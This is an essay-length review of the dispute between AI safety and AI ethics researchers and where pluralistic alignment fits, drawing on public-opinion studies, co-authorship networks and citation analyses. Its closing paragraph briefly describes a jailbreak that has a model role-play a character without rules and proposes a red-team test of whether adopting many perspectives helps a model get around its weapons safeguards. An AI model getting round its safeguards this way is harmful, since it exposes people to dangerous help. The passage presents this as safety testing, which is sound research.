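Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks concern about one AI risk usually increases concern about others. In his view, explaining a new reason to fear something rarely makes people less afraid of it for the old reasons, and it may make them more suspicious of the whole technology. He read Hoes and Gilardi's results as showing that warnings of extinction clearly raise concern about immediate harms. This overstates the results, since only one of the increases was statistically significant.

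Mowshowitz acknowledges that people with a limited budget have to choose, and that some quick fixes for today's systems would not work on more powerful ones. But he thinks most measures against everyday harms either help prevent extinction or have no effect on the risk.

He makes an exception for worries about who controls AI. In his experience, people who fear that the wrong company or country will end up in charge often treat this as more important than everything else, and assume that somebody will be able to control the AI. Measures against one danger can make the other worse. For example, giving many groups their own copies of a very powerful model would stop any one of them from dominating, but would make the model almost impossible to recall if it turned out to be dangerous.

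This exception is important for pluralistic alignment. The evidence that concerns about AI complement each other comes from harms such as bias and job losses, while Mowshowitz expects conflict over the distribution of power, which is much closer to the question of whose values AI serves. But the conflict is between particular solutions, and letting the public help write a chatbot's rules does not require distributing copies of the model.

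A study of campaign messages suggests that people worried about extinction may help their own cause by talking about nearer harms. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). The messages covered jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall.

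The researchers asked about willingness to act, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that nearer harms worry the public more, although people often interpret it that way. Respondents who chose one message as the best also had to pass over three others, so the scores can't show whether caring about jobs makes a person care less about extinction. Not every nearer harm scored well. Inequality, the theme closest to the question of whom AI serves, was among the weaker ones, although it appealed to people aged 25 to 34.

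Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with the harms people already care about and press for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. For example, outrage over a chatbot's part in a teenager's suicide might lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They admit the outrage might instead lead only to age limits on chatbots. They again compare this approach to environmentalism, where separate campaigns on air quality, wildlife and energy eventually grew into one lasting political cause.

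### Whether concern about values displaces concern about extinction

Yudkowsky's side of the dispute needs evidence of the opposite effect, that attention to AI's values makes people care less about catastrophe. No published study appears to have tested this for viewpoint balance or any other part of pluralistic alignment. A commenter on Mowshowitz's article pointed out that Hoes and Gilardi's finding doesn't necessarily hold in reverse. Someone who has just read about a chatbot's political slant might conclude that AI's real problems are familiar ones that a company can fix with an update.

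Hoes and Gilardi's public data could provide a partial test of whether reading about immediate harms reduces fear of extinction. One of their groups read only about immediate harms and then rated existential risks. The article charts each group's average ratings for June but gives regression results only for the headlines about extinction. Another researcher could use the data to compare the group that read about immediate harms with the control group. This would test the effect of immediate harms in general, so a study of viewpoint balance would need its own headlines.

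Mowshowitz believes that concern about AI ethics has harmed efforts to prevent extinction, mainly by making "safety" a suspect word among American officials. This claim concerns dilution, and he supports it with his impression of Washington rather than a measurement.

Internet searches provide weak evidence that interest in nearer harms can spread to extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues found a small rise in searches for "AI extinction" in August 2025, during a far larger surge in searches about AI and suicide that followed the death of a 16-year-old in California. They concluded that the two rises were connected. Searches for "AI regulation" also rose then, after years near zero. But a single episode can't establish the cause, and suicide is a very different subject from political balance.

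Even if debates about values made people less afraid of extinction, support for preventing it might not fall much. The consultancy Engagious reports in *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) that people supported six proposed AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The proposals included an emergency "kill switch" and tighter export controls on AI chips.

### Worry and attention

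Psychologists have studied a similar question using the idea of a "finite pool of worry": people can only worry so much, so more concern about one threat means less about others. The rival idea is that worry about one threat spreads to others, which *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls affect generalisation. Researchers could compare the two ideas during the pandemic, because a frightening new problem arrived suddenly while climate change continued.

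Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, however, describes the evidence as mixed and cites research in which worry about the climate fell during the pandemic or wars.

In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) distinguished worry from attention and found that as attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. If concern about AI follows the same pattern, Hoes and Gilardi could be right that people stay worried about bias after reading about extinction, and the critics could still be right that bias gets less discussion. The comparison is imperfect because a story about one danger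 of AI may lead readers to think about others, whereas a story about a virus does not lead them to think about the climate.

Institutions have tighter limits on attention than individuals do. A summit with four roundtables on risk can't add one on who chooses AI's values without dropping another or lengthening the programme. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Three of the four roundtables at the British summit fit that description, though one event is a small sample.

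The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once accepted the distraction argument and has since said he was wrong. He distinguishes the opinions of individuals from the work of the coalitions that lobby for policies, and he thinks distraction has happened in neither. In his view, the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, though they are generally unwilling to work together. His change of mind carries some weight, but it rests on examples rather than a count of bills or hearings.

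Legislators can also save time by writing one law for several problems. Independent audits could check both whether a model is biased and whether it helps people make weapons. The overlap is smaller with the question of whose values AI follows, since an audit for weapons risks would not reveal who chose a chatbot's political defaults or give anyone else a say in them. A conference with a fixed number of talks has to reject one paper for each it adds, though the rejected paper may be about neither extinction nor whose values AI follows.

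Public worry can change both how many people an AI company assigns to risk and how managers divide them. Suppose a hypothetical company has 100 people working on AI's risks, split equally between extinction and present concerns, including whose values its models follow. Public fear about extinction leads managers to expand the staff to 120 and assign 60% of them to extinction. Present concerns then have 48 people, two fewer than before, even though the company is taking risk more seriously. If the managers had expanded the staff to 130 with the same division, present concerns would have gained two people. The two kinds of work can therefore compete for staff inside a company even when public worry about one risk increases worry about the other.

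## How the two communities publish, cite and describe each other

Researchers who compete for staff or call each other's work a distraction can still read that work and write papers together. If the two communities did neither, each would probably repeat the other's work and misjudge its value. Several studies have looked for such a split, but nearly all compare AI safety with AI ethics, and each of those fields overlaps only partly with pluralistic alignment.

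### Who writes papers together

Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of those papers, linking any two who had written one together.

Their main measure was homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Here it means the share of links that join two people from the same field, which was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers' links and 68.2% for ethics researchers' links. The overall figure is higher than the other two because a link between the fields counts only once in the total but lowers both fields' figures. For example, if there were 100 links within safety, 77 within ethics and 36 between them, 177 of all 213 links would stay within a field (83%), but only 100 of the safety researchers' 136 links would (74%).

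Of the co-authorship links, 83.1% stay within one field, compared with the roughly half that would if people chose co-authors without regard to field. Part of this apparent divide comes from how Roytburg and Miller sorted people. They labelled each person by the keywords in that person's papers, and co-authors share the keywords of any paper they write together, so a pure safety researcher can never have a pure ethics researcher as a co-author. For example, if Ann and Ben write a paper on deception by AI systems, both get safety keywords, and neither can count as purely an ethics researcher, whatever else they have written.

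The links between the fields must therefore involve people whose papers matched both lists of keywords. These people made up 51% of the network, and Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned each of them to the side they leaned toward. Since half the regular authors have some connection to both subjects, the network is less divided than it appears from the headline figure. Some of that overlap is superficial, though, because the safety keywords include common words such as "testing" and "validation".

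The same problem weakens their test against chance. They shuffled the labels at random and found significantly less homophily, but shuffling also breaks the connection between people's labels and the papers they share. Specialists in most subjects write mainly with each other, so a fairer comparison would apply the same method to two other neighbouring subjects, such as machine translation and speech recognition.

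Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers. Of these chains, 58% passed through the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, which suggests that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The table compares this result and three others with two kinds of random network. To make the first, the researchers kept every link and shuffled the labels, and to make the second, they kept each person's number of links but changed whom the links led to.

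| Measure | Actual network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains between fields carried by the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Chains carried by the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Chains carried by the top 5%, without the 100 best-connected authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| Pairs from different fields within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% | – |

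With the labels shuffled, the top 5% of authors still carried nearly as many chains as in the actual network. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific authors connecting the whole network, and has little to do with safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller call the connection between the fields extremely fragile, partly because the top 1%'s share fell to zero when they removed the 100 best-connected authors. It also fell to zero in both random networks, which is unsurprising because the top 1% is only about 46 people.

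The last row is better evidence of distance between the fields, since fewer pairs are within five steps than chance would predict. But only 15.0% of ethics researcher pairs are within five steps, compared with 23.6% of safety researcher pairs. A typical ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. The ethics side looks more like a set of scattered groups than a closed community. At seven steps, the difference between pairs within a field and pairs across fields is no longer statistically significant.

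Co-authorship is also a narrow measure of contact. Two groups that read and cite each other constantly would still look separate if they never wrote a paper together. The study also leaves out journals, preprints and online forums, where much of the work on existential safety appears.

### Where pluralistic alignment falls

Roytburg and Miller's keywords leave out pluralism, which probably caused their search to exclude relevant papers, not just misfile a few. The abstract of the 2024 roadmap by Sorensen and colleagues contains none of the 216 keywords. Although the paper appeared at one of the twelve conferences, the keyword search would probably have removed it before it reached the language model. The study may contain little about pluralistic alignment simply because the search missed much of that work.

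In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) classified papers as ethics or safety mainly by where they came from. They counted everything at the two main AI ethics conferences as ethics, and drew safety papers from an existing collection and from 35 prominent laboratories and researchers. By that rule, the DARPA-funded method for steering a model toward chosen values is an ethics paper because it appeared at an ethics conference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found some concerns almost only in ethics papers, including the poor understanding of pluralistic values.

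*Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that people sometimes treat alignment as a third camp and sometimes as part of safety or ethics. Different studies could therefore count the same pluralism researcher as part of the safety community, count them as outside it, or leave them out entirely. None of these studies shows how closely pluralism researchers are connected to people working on extinction risk.

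### How often papers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score 3,536 papers on how directly each engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The table shows the results.

| How the paper treats the other field | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Engages with its positions but does not combine the fields' concerns ("radical confrontation") | 26 (1.5%) | 6 (0.3%) |
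| Combines their concerns but does not engage with its positions ("compartmentalized coexistence") | 24 (1.4%) | 48 (2.7%) |
| Does both ("critical bridging") | 21 (1.2%) | 38 (2.1%) |
| Does little of either ("disengagement") | 96.0% | 94.8% |

The exact counts are uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers, their agreement with the model, corrected for chance, was only 0.48 on the first question and 0.38 on the second. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check. The main result is still believable because even large errors would leave most papers in the bottom row.

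A paper that never mentions the other field isn't necessarily hostile to it, since someone who writes about a flaw in a training algorithm may have no reason to mention hiring discrimination. Safety papers mention ethics more often than the reverse; 60% of them never do, compared with 75% of ethics papers that never mention safety. But most of these mentions are brief. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the second row may contain more safety papers because researchers have taken up recent calls for a sociotechnical approach, such as Lazar and Nelson's, without much of the substance of AI ethics.

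The few papers that engage with the other field are often about whose values an AI system should follow. About 31% of both the bridging and the confrontational papers discuss moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. Methods for learning what people want, such as training on human ratings, come up in 25% of the bridging papers, 38% of the confrontational ones and 10% of the disengaged ones.

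The bridging papers typically use a technique from safety research to address an ethical question, such as which moral views a model should express. The confrontational papers express doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target. Both questions are central to pluralistic alignment, so the two fields engage with each other most on the subject that some people call a distraction. They hardly engage on protecting models from attack, which a fifth of the disengaged papers cover but none of the bridging or confrontational papers do.

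Even the papers that engage with the other field seldom reject a specific risk or safeguard outright. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a model to record each paper's position on particular risks and safeguards, and only 1.4% of the 1,254 entries were outright objections. Another 26% accepted a risk or safeguard with conditions. This fits a dispute over priorities better than one over whether the other side's problems exist, although conference papers are probably more polite than social media posts.

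### A small check of citations

Reference lists show whether researchers know the other side's work and what they use it for. The three documents below are too few to represent either field. They are the roadmap that defined the three forms of pluralism, a later paper on pluralistic alignment, and a major report on the risks of advanced AI.

Sorensen and colleagues cite a good deal of safety research in their roadmap. They take their definition of alignment partly from a 2018 research agenda led by Jan Leike, who later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team. They also cite a study of the limits of training on human feedback and a set of moral judgements that Andrew Critch helped compile. They do not cite Bostrom, Yudkowsky or Stuart Russell, who wrote the best-known arguments that AI could cause human extinction.

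Sorensen and colleagues cite Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard with modern methods. Cotra worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, but they cite her essay for a point about how representative a model's designers and raters are, not for its argument about dangerous AI. They use safety researchers' methods without discussing the risk of catastrophe.

Sorensen and colleagues briefly suggest that their work could help with safety. They think an Overton-pluralistic model could aid scalable oversight, which means finding ways for people to supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot easily check themselves. The model would show a person several reasonable answers to compare before judging one. Sorensen and colleagues did not test this idea.

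LaCroix, who writes about power and pluralism, engages with catastrophic risk more directly in 2026. His references include Bengio's essay on how rogue AIs might arise, a paper on the dangers of superintelligent agents, and Critch and Russell's classification of society-wide risks.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, list pluralistic alignment among the technical safeguards that developers can build into a model, alongside methods for resisting attacks and removing dangerous knowledge. They say pluralistic alignment techniques reduce how much models favour particular viewpoints, but that it is hard to design a widely accepted way to balance conflicting views. Their discussion of human disagreement cites about 20 of the report's more than 1,300 references.

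They also report an argument, citing five works, that most technical approaches to pluralistic alignment may "distract from" deeper problems such as bias and concentrated power. This is the usual complaint about extinction research, applied to pluralism research. Someone who wants to change who controls AI companies may see a better method of averaging opinions as avoiding the subject, which is close to Kasirzadeh's worry about value-washing. Researchers on pluralistic alignment can therefore face the charge of distraction from both sides.

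The report's scope has also changed. The first edition, published in January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, though Roytburg and Miller accused it of largely neglecting bias and fairness. The 2026 edition dropped those four subjects to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems and to complement a new United Nations scientific panel. The accusation therefore fits the second edition better, although that edition still covers threats to human autonomy. Kasirzadeh was one of its writers, and Alondra Nelson and Arvind Narayanan were among its senior advisers, so the group behind the narrower scope included some of the critics.

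### What each side says about the other

Part of the dispute is more personal and doesn't show up in counts of papers. In *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) collected the complaints each side makes about the other. They considered the subject so sensitive that they withheld some of their references and thanked nobody by name.

Many of the ethics side's complaints are about evidence. Critics say that people worried about extinction put numbers on events that have never happened, draw poor comparisons with nuclear weapons, and rarely explain how AI would cause extinction. Other complaints are about the safety community itself, which critics describe as mostly white, male, wealthy and highly educated, and therefore badly placed to speak for humanity. Some trace its ideas to eugenics. Critics also say that safety researchers have been more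 successful at recruiting students and placing allies in government, while some people who warned about biased algorithms suffered professionally for it.

People on the safety side complain that critics answer their arguments with insults, calling their worries a fetish, a religion or "criti-hype" (criticism that repeats a company's own exaggerations). They think critics who dismiss language models as "spicy autocorrect" have not considered what systems built on those models might do. Some compare working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

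Roytburg and Miller also describe a complaint from engineers, which they call the scoping argument, that calls for justice or inclusivity may be right but do not specify what to change in a model. Pluralistic alignment is partly an answer to this complaint, since its researchers turn demands for representation into measurable quantities, such as the distance between a model's answers and a population's.

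Bristow and colleagues consider both pictures caricatures. It is misleading to call bias a "near-term" problem when it will probably last for decades, or loss of control a "long-term" one when it could do serious damage within ten years. Longtermism is itself a view in ethics, and biased policing is a safety problem for the people it affects. Both sides think companies neglect their responsibilities, and they support many of the same regulations. Opinions on extinction also don't follow party lines.

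They found some real differences beneath the caricatures, and these would remain even if the two sides were more civil to each other. The largest is over how likely AI is to escape human control. Many ethics researchers consider that risk negligible for the foreseeable future. The two sides also tend to have different moral priorities. Safety researchers more often try to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who already bear most of the burdens.

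None of the complaints Bristow and colleagues list is about pluralistic alignment. They recommend public participation in decisions about AI as a way to bring the sides together, and their examples include OpenAI's grants for democratic input. Yudkowsky and others who call debates about values a distraction would presumably disagree, but that dispute is much less prominent than the one over extinction and present harms.

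In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) asked which side more often accuses the other of being a distraction. Häggström, a mathematician who places most of his own work on the safety side, had expected the complaints to be roughly equal, but he found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from ethics researchers. The safety researchers he spoke to almost never objected to work on bias or privacy, though they resented being told to stop talking about extinction.

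Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's count partly supports him, since 26 of the 32 confrontational papers came from the ethics side. But people who think another field matters little may ignore it rather than attack it, and ethics researchers complain of being both ignored and criticised. A count of conference papers also misses the essays and interviews in which Yudkowsky has made his complaints.

Häggström thinks the central question is whether the danger of extinction is real. If it is a "ghost story", as one critic called it, money spent on it would do more good elsewhere, but if it is real, trying to silence the people who study it is a serious mistake. He is right that the dispute cannot be settled without answering this question, but the answer would not settle everything, because someone could accept the danger and still think that a particular safety project does little to reduce it.

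He also argues that ethics researchers who dismiss the danger seldom explain why, and that the arguments they do give fail. He infers that they have no good arguments and looks for psychological explanations of their views instead. The inference is weak because people may stay silent for other reasons, such as a belief that the burden of proof lies with those who predict catastrophe. Safety researchers object to much the same treatment when critics attribute their views to wealth or ideology.

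### Different ideas of intelligence

A less personal explanation is that the two sides disagree about what intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) contrasts two views and places many researchers between them. "Realists" think intelligence is a single general capacity that people, animals and machines have to different degrees. "Pluralists" think there are many separate abilities, each suited to particular surroundings, with no common scale for ranking them. Pluralism in this sense is a view about minds and has no necessary connection to pluralism about values.

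One realist definition, by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, measures intelligence by how well an agent achieves its goals across many environments:

Υ = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + w₃V₃ + …

Each V is the agent's success in one environment, and each w is the weight given to that environment. Suppose a desert ant scores 9 at finding its way home across bare sand and 1 in a forest, while a human hiker scores 3 and 6. With equal weights of one half, the ant wins 5 to 4.5. If the forest gets three quarters of the weight, the hiker wins 5.25 to 3. This illustrates the pluralist's objection that nothing in nature determines how much each environment should count.

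Realists and pluralists interpret the same results differently. When a larger model improves at law, programming and mathematics together, a realist sees a general ability growing and expects it to exceed ours eventually, while a pluralist sees a system getting better at many separate tests. Oldenburg and colleagues quote a remark that making the realist's kind of claim is like saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward the moon. Realists therefore tend to worry most about superintelligence and look for one general method of alignment, while pluralists tend to worry about particular uses, such as software that advises judges, and want different rules for each.

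Both sides can cite the evidence so far. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models had improved in mathematics, coding and working on their own, but still failed at some tasks people find simple. Steady improvement across so many subjects fits the realist view somewhat better, though a pluralist can reply that developers trained the models on all those subjects.

This explanation probably accounts for only part of the split. Oldenburg and colleagues drew it from researchers' writings and did not survey researchers to see whether their ideas about intelligence predict which risks they work on. A person can fear catastrophe without believing in general intelligence, since a system good only at designing viruses could kill a great many people. Critch's worry about many separate AI systems does not require a single superintelligence either.

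The link to pluralistic alignment is even looser. Oldenburg and colleagues associate research on cultural values with the pluralist view of intelligence because both stress context. But a realist about intelligence who expects one system to become smarter than everyone has an especially strong reason to ask whose values it will follow.

### Shared venues and joint work

Besides the 2023 Stanford workshop and the sociotechnical research agenda, a conference and an association bring the two groups together. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, hosted a workshop on pluralistic alignment in 2024 and a tutorial covering both pluralism and existential safety in 2025. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has both subjects in its name.

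The two communities can meet at the same conference without exchanging many ideas. Roytburg and Miller point out that even IASEAI's call for papers puts safety and ethics in separate tracks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not make sociotechnical safety a separate category in their study because they thought it unclear what the term means in practice or how the work differs from other safety research.

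Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) valued IASEAI but felt it still leaned toward safety because "the safety groups have money and presence". One said that AI safety researchers had not yet accepted studies of people as a necessary part of testing a system. That is a practical obstacle for pluralistic alignment, since nobody can tell whether a model represents a group without asking the group's members. Other interviewees were more hopeful and thought the two communities had the same goals and differed mainly in methods.

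Working on a shared problem may be easier than merging two communities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest studying how safeguards interfere with each other. For example, filters that reduce abusive language can also make a model treat marginalised groups worse, so a team that looks only at abuse may report success while another team finds new harm. In 2020, Critch stressed the danger that many AI systems that are safe individually could be unsafe together, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers that engaged with the other field on this problem.

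Roytburg and Miller propose joint tests, such as one that requires a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat groups fairly. A similar test would suit steerable pluralism. Attackers sometimes get around a model's safeguards by asking it to play a character who has no rules, and this might work better on a model trained to adopt any perspective. Researchers could ask a model to argue faithfully from fifty moral and religious outlooks, then check whether any of them made it more likely to help build a weapon. The results would show pluralism researchers which perspectives a model can safely adopt and safety researchers whether steering had opened a new way around its safeguards.
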